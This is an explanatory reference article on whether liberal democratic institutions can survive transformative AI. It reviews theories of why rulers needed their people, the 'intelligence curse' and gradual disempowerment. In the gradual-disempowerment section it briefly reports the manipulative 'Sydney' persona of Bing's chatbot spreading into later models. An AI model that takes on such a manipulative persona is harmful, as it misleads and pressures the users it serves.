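# Preserving liberal democratic institutions under transformative AI

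## What is the case for protecting liberal institutions?

Liberal institutions are competitive elections, individual rights, independent courts, separated powers and markets under law. Some writers on AI risk argue that protecting these institutions would also protect humanity's long-run future. They worry that AI could become so good at work, administration and war that people in power stop needing everyone else, and that a country, or the whole world, could then permanently lose its freedoms. These writers start from the political arrangements around AI, whereas most researchers on AI risk start by asking how an AI system might cause a disaster.

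### Liberalism, democracy and "democratising AI"

The phrase "liberal democracy" joins two ideas. Liberalism concerns what no ruler may do to you, while democracy concerns who picks the rulers. A government can have one without the other. An elected majority can vote to close a minority's newspapers, which is democratic but illiberal. Hong Kong in the last years of British rule was roughly the reverse, with independent courts and a lively press under a governor whom London appointed.

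Writers on AI differ over how much democracy matters relative to individual rights. *Liberalism Forever*, by Goldstein and Salib, defends liberalism as a way to govern the far future and defines it as market economies under democratic government. It counts separated powers as a democratic institution alongside elections, and it treats rights of property, contract, speech and voting as the rules that settle how markets and democracy work in detail. Dickens (2026), in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, ranks the vote well below property rights and individual liberties. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.) Dickens wrote "liberalism" in a first draft but changed it to "liberal democracy" because readers too easily take "liberalism" for the opposite of conservatism. Someone who puts individual rights first might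 be alarmed by a plan to place a very powerful AI under majority control, even if the plan might satisfy someone who cares mainly about democracy.

The phrase "democratising AI" causes confusion. Dickens, in *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, uses it to mean wide access, where many people each have their own capable AI. This differs from having a single AI controlled by an elected government or by popular vote, because in both of those cases 51% of the people could use the AI against the other 49%. Wide access might protect liberty by giving everyone some means of defending their own interests.

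Dickens sketches how a society might get there. Everyone first receives an AI assistant that falls short of superintelligence. Developers then improve the technology only slightly, so that the new model could not defeat all the old ones together, give the new model to everyone, and repeat. A developer who withheld the newest model would come into conflict with the rest of the world and lose. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of working.

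### Transformative AI, and where AI stood in late 2026

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of how it works inside. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, and means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. This definition leaves open whose intentions the system follows, so an AI that faithfully obeys a would-be dictator is aligned. Much of the case for liberal institutions concerns that situation. Dickens calls the dangers that remain after someone solves alignment "post-alignment risks".

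By November 2026 AI was doing some of the work of building better AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and found that the abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, all came to think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate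 slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more cautious. It reports that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and that humans remained central to the work.

### Risks, and the conditions that raise or lower them

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove would meet the second part of this definition, even if the population were growing. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that people can no longer reverse.

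Existential risk is usually sorted by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a second way of dividing it, borrowed from public health. Researchers there count ill health by disease, but they also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked, because smoking raises the rate of several diseases. *Existential risk factor*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, defines an existential risk factor as a condition that makes existential catastrophe more likely, and a security factor as one that makes it less likely. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six and guesses that ending the prospect of such a war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, which is more than one and a half percentage points.

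Those who want to protect liberal institutions are in effect claiming that the institutions are a security factor. A toy calculation shows what the claim involves. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 10% if liberal institutions hold and 25% if they fail, and suppose they have a 40% chance of failing. (These numbers are invented.) The total risk is then

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 25% = 16%.

Guaranteeing the institutions would bring the risk down to 10%. A more modest programme that cut their chance of failing from 40% to 30% would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points. The benefit of protecting institutions therefore depends on how much higher the risk is if they fail, and on how far anyone can reduce their chance of failing. The institutions must also cause the difference in risk. If rich and peaceful countries tend to be both liberal and safe, a naive comparison would overstate the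 institutions' effect by including the effects of wealth and peace.

Losing liberal institutions could raise the risk from other sources, for instance because a government that punishes people for reporting bad news handles a pandemic or a dangerous AI badly. Unlike smoking, it could also be the catastrophe itself, if the loss were permanent. Anyone estimating the benefits of protection has to separate these two effects to avoid counting some of the same harm twice. Not every liberty lowers every risk, since the freedom to publish extends to people who would publish a recipe for a pathogen.

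### The argument in five premises

Writers who make this case seldom set it out step by step, and they stress different parts of it. Their combined argument has five premises.

1. Liberal institutions make the powerful serve people's welfare and correct mistakes. A government that faces an election has a reason to supply what voters want, and a firm with competitors has a reason to make what customers will buy. Courts and newspapers expose failures, and voters can remove a bad government without a war. Dickens rests the welfare half on a plain observation, that free people are reasonably good at improving their own lives. The correction of mistakes matters most when nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Goldstein and Salib separate the question of which outcomes would be best, on which reasonable people disagree, from the question of which institutions are likely to find good ones. They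 think the second deserves more attention than it gets.

2. These institutions last because rulers depend on people and no faction can overpower the rest. A judge has no army. A court's ruling binds a president because officials and soldiers expect one another to obey it, and because defiance would cost the president something. Part of that cost comes from leverage, which is whatever people can withhold or threaten (work, taxes, military service, votes, revolt) to make rulers heed them. The rest comes from a balance among the strong. The most powerful person in the world today, Dickens points out, has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Either support can go while the other stands: a king with oil wells may have little use for his subjects' taxes and still fear his generals, and a junta that has crushed every rival may still need miners to dig.

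3. Transformative AI could weaken both supports. A strike threatens nobody if machines do the work, and a soldier's refusal to fire loses its force if machines do the policing. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, thinks this could happen without any coup. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Hadshar describes a small elite with AI so capable that law, elections, public pressure and strikes continue on paper and cease to have much effect. Dickens has a more abrupt version, in which whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat all opposition. *AGI governments and free societies* adds a danger from the opposite direction. The paper builds on the "narrow corridor" of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, their term for the range in which state and society are both strong enough to keep each other in check. AGI could push a country out of the corridor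 towards despotism, through surveillance and control. It could also push it towards an absent state, if private groups with AGI outclass the government and people stop regarding it as legitimate. Weakening the state is therefore no general recipe for protecting freedom.

4. The loss could be permanent. Dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, lost a war or ran out of money, or when troops would not shoot at a crowd. AI might close several of these exits together. A machine army need not contain anyone who can change sides, an AI could go on carrying out a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death, and a regime that covered the world would have no foreign enemy to lose to. This is the premise that turns a political disaster into an existential one. It also creates an awkward problem for the defenders of liberal democracy, as Dickens acknowledges, because locking in liberal democracy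 would shut out any better form of government that people might discover later. The institutions worth preserving on this argument are ones that people can still amend.

5. Measures taken now can preserve the supports or replace them. Preserving them might mean keeping human beings in posts where a refusal still counts, or preventing any one group from controlling all the strongest systems. Replacing them would mean giving people some new hold over their rulers once their labour no longer provides one. The word "now" is important, because people would have to win these measures with the same leverage that the third premise expects them to lose. How long they have is a matter of dispute. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues suggests a year or two at most for some of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that even among people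 who fear an AI takeover, most thought such extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

Someone can reject one of these premises and keep others. If the fourth is false, losing liberal institutions would be a grave harm, but people might recover from it, though the world could be worse at handling other dangers in the meantime. If the third is false, the institutions need the same care as always, and AI gives no special reason for alarm. Someone who accepts the first four premises but rejects the fifth agrees about the danger and sees no remedy within ordinary politics, which some people give as a reason to stop the technology instead.

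### Four views of what to do

Some writers, including Goldstein and Salib, want to defend existing liberal institutions and adapt them, perhaps radically, to AI. Others expect people to lose the leverage they get from work and taxes, and look for new sources of leverage, mostly for citizens. The essay series *AGI and liberal democracy* also considers what "AI middle powers" might do to preserve liberal democracy. A third group wants democracies to lead in AI because it thinks the winner of the race may decide who permanently controls the future. Goldstein and Salib cite the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner for this possibility.

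The last camp thinks only a halt would work. Dickens argues that it makes no difference whether a democracy or a totalitarian state builds superintelligence first, and favours a treaty among the major countries against building dangerous AI. In Dickens's view, even the gradual plan of giving everyone slightly better assistants would need a binding agreement, chip monitoring, and some way to stop a country that broke the rules, because AI would have to be slowed down enough to keep power balanced.

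## Why have rulers needed their people?

For most of recorded history, small groups ruled and nearly everyone else obeyed. Then, mostly in the last two centuries, ruling groups in many countries accepted elections that they could lose. Social scientists have long asked why those groups gave up power and why their successors did not take it back. Many of the answers concern what rulers needed from the people they ruled, such as soldiers, taxes, skilled work or public order. These answers are the main evidence for the premise that liberal institutions last because rulers depend on people. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has used them to forecast that democracy may fade once machines do most of the work. Any such forecast depends on how well these answers explain the history.

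### Votes as a promise

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich agreed to give the poor the vote because they feared revolution, even though a poor majority would probably use the vote to tax them. Promising better treatment would not have calmed the poor, because the rich could break that promise as soon as the danger passed, while the vote would be harder to take back.

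Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a country's income is 100 a year, of which the poor majority gets 30. A successful revolt would destroy part of the economy but leave the poor with 60 a year from then on. Revolt is possible only one year in four, say when a slump or a lost war has brought people onto the streets. In such a year the rich offer the poor 50. The poor know that the offer will lapse when the streets empty, so over the long run they expect an average of

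(50 + 3 × 30) / 4 = 35.

That is well short of 60, so they revolt. A bigger bribe doesn't help either. If the rich handed over the entire 100 in every threatened year, the average would still be only 47.5. The vote does help, because a poor majority can then set taxes in the quiet years too. If voting secures them 60 every year, they have nothing to gain from revolt, and the rich keep 40 instead of losing everything. (The averages treat a payment ten years away as worth the same as one today, which the published model does not.)

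Oddly, the model predicts that well-organised people are less likely to get the vote than people who can threaten revolt only occasionally, because they can expect payments to continue without it. Suppose the poor could revolt three years in four. A payment of 70 in each of those years averages (3 × 70 + 30) / 4 = 60, so the rich can match the gains from revolt with payments alone. The rich also keep control of the government, which is safer for them than trusting a majority to stop at 60. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck while Britain and France got wider suffrage. Germany fits this explanation only partly, because all German men over 25 could vote after 1870, although the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers.

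One important assumption here is that any revolt the poor attempt will succeed. If a revolt can fail, and failure leaves the rebels with nothing, then a revolt with even odds is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 on average, which is what the poor already have. If the odds are worse, the poor do better not to revolt, and the rich need not concede votes or money. The argument therefore depends on how likely the army and the police are to win, and on whether they will fight at all.

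The other assumption is that nobody can revoke the right to vote, which fits French history in the period poorly. Frenchmen won universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but 2.8 million of them lost the vote under new restrictions in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851.

Britain fits better. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, told Parliament that he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 Reform Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. What followed also looks like the redistribution that the model predicts. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school went from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. (The First World War must account for some of the taxes.)

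Riots at home are weak evidence that riots cause reform, however, because the same crisis might produce both. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) avoids this problem by counting revolutions abroad. A revolution in Paris might well frighten the king of Denmark, but Danish party politics did not cause it. Across 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe raised the share of potential voters who had the vote by just under two percentage points in the short run. Because a wide franchise tended to stay wide, the estimated long-run effect is about 33 points. This is strong evidence that revolutions abroad moved governments to reform, but the method cannot fully separate the effect of fear from that of ideas, since news of a revolution spreads both.

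Fear could also lead rulers to pay people off or lock them up, so this result does not single out the commitment model. The model's prediction about frequent unrest does distinguish it from most rival theories. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the proposition containing that prediction, which makes evidence on whether it holds in practice more useful. One test comes from Russia, where Tsar Alexander II created elected district assemblies, the zemstva, in 1864. They could levy taxes and spend them on schools and health care. The law fixed the peasants' share of the seats in each district, and the share varied widely. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compared these shares with records of peasant unrest from 1851 to 1863. Peasants got fewer seats where they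 had rebelled more often, as the model predicts. The result held when the researchers used only the differences in unrest that they could trace to the past extent of serfdom or to religious divisions.

Another test went against the model. If payments substitute for votes, unrest should have helped peasant schooling more in districts without assemblies than in those with them, but the data showed the reverse. Perhaps officials gave fewer assembly seats to peasants they distrusted.

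Case histories support the theory less than the statistics do. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) cites Art's study of 16 Western democratisations, which found significant evidence that fear of revolution drove the reform in only two cases and ambiguous evidence in three more. Both kinds of result can be right, because fear may make reform more likely across a continent without being the main motive in most of the countries that reformed.

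### The price of a supporter

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains why rulers depend on supporters without relying on revolutions. It starts from the fact that every leader needs the support of some group, called the winning coalition, to stay in office. In a military dictatorship this might be a few hundred officers, and in a democracy it is roughly the number of voters it takes to win. The coalition comes from a larger group called the selectorate, which is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader.

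Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend on staying in power. Divided among 1,000 supporters, that is $100,000 each. Divided among 5 million, it is $20 each, and few people will stay loyal for $20. Now suppose the same $100 million could instead pay for a clean water supply worth $50 to every citizen. A leader who needs 5 million supporters should build it, since each of them would gain more from the water than from the cash. A leader who needs only 1,000 should hand out the cash, since each of those supporters would otherwise get $50 worth of water instead of $100,000. Two equally greedy leaders would therefore govern very differently if one needed far more supporters than the other.

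The theory also explains why supporters put up with bad leaders. In a one-party state with millions of nominal voters and a coalition of 1,000, someone who defects to a challenger has little chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, because the challenger has millions of others to choose from. Supporters therefore stay loyal, and the leader can reward them less. In a democracy, a defector has a good chance of being on the winning side next time, so the leader has to work harder to keep supporters.

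This tells us how leaders treat people once they need them, but much less about why they came to need more of them. One proposed explanation is that reformers widened the vote to shift politicians from handing out favours to providing public services. Treisman found that this probably fitted only 1–2% of democratisations. The core of the theory is also hard to test, because dictators do not publish the size of their coalitions, and estimating it from how open a country's institutions are comes close to measuring democracy itself.

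### Soldiers and weapons

Rulers have also needed people to fight. This military explanation is one of several that *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviewed. Von Knebel grouped political science, economics, international relations and security studies theories about why democracy spread, examined the evidence for each group, and asked whether AI would strengthen or weaken the conditions each theory relies on. The review focused on transitions that rulers began or helped along, and set aside factors that von Knebel considered less central and harder to influence, such as democratic neighbours and past experience of pluralism.

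According to the military explanation, leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they also granted political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also required taxes, and taxpayers asked for a say in return. Statistical results are mixed. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to reform, but Przeworski found little or none in his study of 348 franchise extensions, as summarised by Treisman.

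Timing alone cannot show that votes were a reward for service. Sweden stayed out of the First World War but still conceded full democracy in 1918, amid strikes and a severe economic crisis, with revolutions nearby in Russia and Germany. In Germany, army units were in revolt, and a government in that position may fear its soldiers more than it feels grateful to them.

Von Knebel found little correlation around the world between democracy and a heavily armed population, although supporters of the American right to bear arms often say that an armed public stops a government from abusing its power. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but Libyans still needed help from NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. Defenders of the theory reply that citizens do not have to be able to win, as long as the government would lose a lot by crushing them.

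Von Knebel concludes from this evidence that fear of removal was probably not the driving force behind modern democracy. That conclusion is too strong, because private gun ownership is a poor measure of how much rulers have to fear. Strikers can stop an economy without guns, and soldiers can change sides. Aidt and Jensen's evidence on revolutions abroad bears more directly on the question, and it supports the opposite conclusion.

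*Anarchy as Architect*, by MacInnes and co-authors, argues that competition between states pushes each of them towards whatever internal arrangements suit the best available weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small warrior elite could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of people, and rulers came to need them. Armoured horsemen moved power back towards the few who could afford a horse, armour and years of training. Mass-produced firearms then made big armies decisive again, and most institutions of modern Western democracy date from that period.

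Other work supports parts of this story. *State building in historical perspective* (Boix, 2014) describes how a roving bandit can become a ruler by settling down and collecting regular payments from farmers instead of looting them once. Whether that arrangement lasts depends partly on how well the bandit fights compared with the farmers and other bandits. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reports that monarchies tend to arise where military technology favours looters, for instance those with horses. On competition, *Technological Change and the International System* finds from two centuries of data that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states.

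There are large exceptions, though. The Assyrian kings fielded big armies with iron weapons and remained despots. The Ottoman sultans and the Russian tsars armed their soldiers with guns for centuries without giving them a vote. A ruler who needs many soldiers has a reason to bargain with them, but can also conscript them, watch them and shoot deserters. Weapons seem to affect how hard it is to exclude people from power, but much also depends on other causes.

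### Schools, incomes and elections worth losing

Factories also made ordinary people valuable as educated workers. By the late nineteenth century, employers in Britain and the United States increasingly depended on workers who could read, calculate and learn, and public schooling began to look like a good investment even to people who disliked redistribution. Von Knebel points out a weakness in this explanation: schooling takes decades to pay off and the gains spread across the whole economy, so no single factory owner had much reason to pay for it. Either someone acted for employers as a group, or the pressure for schooling came from parents and workers.

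Education does more to explain why democracies lasted. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that people who lose an election will accept the result if they expect to be better off living under the winners than overthrowing them, after counting the costs of doing so. Losing is easier to bear when incomes are fairly equal, because the majority then has less reason to tax the minority heavily. It is also easier when everyone is richer, since losing a thousand dollars hurts a rich person less than a poor one, and when people can move their wealth abroad. The owner of an oilfield cannot do that and has more to fear from voters, which may be one reason why some oil states have become rich without becoming democratic.

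Industrial history fits this account reasonably well. The early factories used unskilled workers at low wages, and inequality and conflict were high. Mass production in the twentieth century relied on semi-skilled and skilled workers, whose wages rose. In the North Atlantic economies, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all), fell from around 0.5 or more in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3. After the Second World War, 75% of the richest fifth of countries were democracies, compared with 9% of the poorest two-fifths. Boix thinks causation ran both ways, because voters supported schools, welfare and antitrust laws that helped growth and spread its benefits.

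Inequality has opposite effects in the two main theories. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it makes the poor more willing to revolt and so makes democracy more likely, and that a very equal society might never democratise. Boix argues that inequality gives the rich more to lose from democracy and so makes them more likely to resist it. Both effects could be real, in which case we can't predict from a rise in inequality alone whether a country will democratise.

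Democracies may also have lasted because they performed well. Von Knebel cites an estimate by Acemoglu and co-authors that democratisation raises GDP per head by about 20%. Spread over 25 years, that gain would add roughly 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which is useful but hard to notice in any one year. Researchers disagree about whether innovation explains the gain. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, but two others found no such link. Democracies also have a good record in war, partly because they choose their wars more carefully. They have also tended to process information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not keep track of a whole economy.

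None of this has made democracy secure. Von Knebel reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. Another study in the review counted 36 democratic breakdowns since the early 1990s, and found that only a fifth of democracies escaped breakdown once they had begun sliding towards autocracy. Treisman, in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, agrees that the erosion in some countries is a concern but considers fears of a global slide into autocracy premature. Even if he is right, these figures suggest that dependence on people is not enough to protect democracy, because the governments that slid towards autocracy still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

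### What rulers' needs leave unexplained

The theories so far mostly assume that rulers shared power deliberately. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman examined 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions, and asked whether the rulers had meant to share power. At least one theory of deliberate choice probably fitted 22–39% of cases, depending on the definition. These theories included heading off revolution, motivating soldiers, outbidding a rival faction and settling a deadlock. Rulers' mistakes probably contributed in 67–85% of cases, though a case can count in both groups. Louis-Philippe of France underestimated his opponents in 1848 and lost his throne. Augusto Pinochet called a vote in Chile that he expected to win, and lost. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions were meant to strengthen the Soviet system but helped to destroy it.

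So even on the most generous definition, theories in which rulers chose democracy leave about three-fifths of cases unexplained. Von Knebel's review concentrates on transitions that rulers led or assisted, which is a gap because democracy followed the forcible removal of the old rulers in up to 49% of Treisman's cases.

Treisman's figures rest on one scholar's reading of the histories and cover only cases in which democracy arrived, so they cannot show how often rulers make similar mistakes and survive. They are also compatible with a weaker claim, that rulers' dependence on others may matter less as a reason to offer democracy than as a reason their mistakes bring them down. Pinochet's miscalculation removed him from power because he needed other commanders' help to ignore the plebiscite result, and they refused. A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation could survive many more mistakes.

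The fall of a ruler does not settle what comes next. The First World War helped bring down Russia's monarchy in 1917 and Germany's in 1918, and within a few years Russia had a one-party dictatorship and Germany an elected parliament. People's beliefs and the organisations ready to take over must have made some of the difference. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Enlightenment ideas explain why poor men got the vote, because those ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden reformed. But they accept that changing values mostly explain votes for women in Britain, where the suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution. Castañeda Dower and colleagues cite Kotkin's argument that elite attitudes, more than crowds, brought down communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. Foreign rivalry can also change what a ruling group will concede, as when fear of communism pushed South Korea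 and Taiwan to redistribute land.

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage argues that government by council was common in early societies around the world, long before factories or mass armies. It tended to appear where rulers had no bureaucracy and could not tell what people were producing, so they had to ask for cooperation and taxes. Where rulers built an effective bureaucracy first, as in China, they had less need to consult anyone, and councils had little chance to develop. European kings were weak administrators for centuries, and the assemblies they had to summon left habits and institutions that later democrats could build on. In his account, inherited tradition is a large part of the explanation for modern democracy, but that tradition began because rulers needed information that only their people could give them.

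## Would rulers still need people if AI did the work?

In 2021 Garfinkel argued that democracy may be limited to the period between industrialisation and the point when machines can do nearly all the work. He gave two reasons, one from the long history of states and one from economics.

States have existed for about 5,000 years, and for all but the last 200 or so nearly all of them were dictatorships. A few small states had democratic features for a while, most famously in ancient Greece, and lost them after a couple of centuries. Someone who knew only this record would not expect the present run to last. Garfinkel put the chance at about four in five that, a thousand years from now, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today, supposing that people and states still exist. A crude rule gives almost the same figure. If we are equally likely to be looking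 at a trend at any point in its life, a trend that has already lasted 200 years has a chance of

200 / (200 + 1,000) = 1/6

of lasting another thousand.

Nobody has counted how often such trends reverse, and Garfinkel's own examples include some that did and some that didn't. Europeans began hunting witches in large numbers around 1500 and had almost stopped by the early eighteenth century. But the spread of Christianity and Islam has not reversed, and neither has the rise of states. Using the first 4,800 years is also a problem, because nearly everyone then lived by farming. If farming made dictatorship normal, those years are evidence about an automated economy only if automation would recreate the conditions that made it normal.

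The explanation must therefore rest mainly on the economic reason, which builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites weigh their fear of revolt against their fear of voters. Industrialization made voters less threatening, because a car factory can't usefully be divided up the way a landlord's estate can, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. It also made revolt more threatening, because cities made it easier to gather a crowd and long supply chains made unrest expensive. Garfinkel expects automation to undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines could put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, since a large class living on welfare payments might vote for heavy redistribution, which would no longer disrupt anyone's work.

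Garfinkel does not put much trust in any one theory of democracy. This one mainly explains why a ruling group would refuse to grant the vote, and it is less informative about countries where voters already choose the government.

### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax gains when its citizens become engineers, so it builds schools, roads and courts. A technology company that needs scarce programmers pays them well and provides perks such as laundry service.

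A rentier state lives on income that few of its citizens help produce, such as oil revenue from abroad. Its rulers can neglect the schools without losing money. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but in 2024 almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day, though decades of war must explain much of that poverty.

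On this argument, AI could do the same to every country. Once it is cheaper and better than a person at almost every job, companies stop hiring. The state loses its income tax revenue and comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. It gets revenue back from spending on power stations and chips, but no longer from spending on education. A state that taxes its AI companies heavily to support the unemployed risks falling behind states that don't. Companies also stop needing people as customers, since people have no wages to spend, and sell land, energy and computing power to one another instead. At best, most people then depend on the charity of whoever controls the AI.

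Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil, because AI does not run out and could do the work of guarding itself. A ruler who relies on oil has some reason to prepare his subjects for other work before it runs out, and he needs people to drill for it and guard the wells. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign of the curse if rich countries' government revenue started to resemble that of oil states. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

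Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, that won't help if the parents have no money and the state has no reason to fund schools. But an elected government does have a reason, because parents vote. The loss of income tax removes only one of the government's two reasons for looking after people, so the bleak outcome also requires votes to lose their effect. They rely on history for this step. The historian Ian Morris found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and Drago and Laine take this as evidence that institutions end up following what the technology of the time rewards. That may be right over centuries, but institutions could still hold out for a long time.

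Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at class. Owners of capital, skilled people and labourers have always needed one another, and AI could end that dependence. Elites would then have an incentive to reverse reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for.

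### Losing influence without a villain

People could also lose their influence without any ruler wanting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen gradually, as AI takes over roles in the economy, culture and the state. People keep these systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly without trying. For example, an economy of human workers and customers has to produce food, and a general cannot easily order soldiers to attack their own families. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never been without it.

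Culture is the least obvious of the three. In the past, a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea can keep spreading even if it ruins the people who believe it. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models slipped easily into the same behaviour.

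A loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely. Suppose people lose their wages to automation and ask the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income. That would support them, but they would depend on the state's payments, and the state would no longer need their taxes. If they ask the state to protect them from manipulative media, the government gets more control over what citizens hear about it. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and use that spending to win rules that let them automate further.

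People could be comfortable, and richer than they are now, while having less and less say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while the cultures remain marginal within modern states. In a worse outcome, AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford them and go hungry while the economy booms.

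Aligning each AI system would not prevent this, because every system could be doing what its user wants. For example, a shipping company's AI might recommend replacing the last human dispatchers, a lobbyist's AI might draft a good case against taxing automation, and a minister's AI might find savings in a college that trains people for jobs that no longer exist. Each user would be satisfied, but together they would leave people with less bargaining power. A company that chose not to automate would lose business to one that did. Alignment would still help, since people could ask trustworthy AI systems to warn them and help them organise, but they would have to act together.

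Two papers try to identify where the process begins. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams have handed their judgement over to the AI, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because people form the values there that they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is thin. It cites only one work, from 2014, for its claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections.

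*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People may well interrupt it. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. American dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automation but won protection against fully automated equipment. These strikes are good evidence that people can resist early. But they worked because the studios and ports still needed the strikers, so they are weak evidence that people could resist once AI can do their work.

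*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The people of a country could lose meaningful influence for decades and still regain it.

### How good is the comparison with oil?

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states fails. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, an early theorist of the rentier state, whose criteria for such a state were that the rent come from abroad and that only a small part of the population help produce it. He wrote that an internal rent, even a substantial one, "is not sufficient". A Gulf monarchy owns its oil, sells it to foreigners and needs few citizens to produce it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners to pay. If they refused, or threatened to stop production, it would lose money just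 as it does when workers strike.

Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi's definition, but foreign oil money frees a ruler from depending on citizens because so few people can withhold it. A domestic AI industry could have the same effect if a handful of companies with small staffs paid most of the tax. Goldstein and Salib accept that ownership matters. The country would effectively be an oil state if the government owned the one dominant AGI, but the state would depend on many citizens if cheap models did most of the valuable work and ownership was broad. They expect redistribution to broaden ownership, since people with money can buy assets.

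Even broad ownership of AI companies would give people less leverage over the state than their work does. When nurses strike, they withhold skills that nobody can take from them. Someone who owns a millionth of an AI company can sell the share but cannot shut down the company's machines. A government can also seize a data centre and keep it running.

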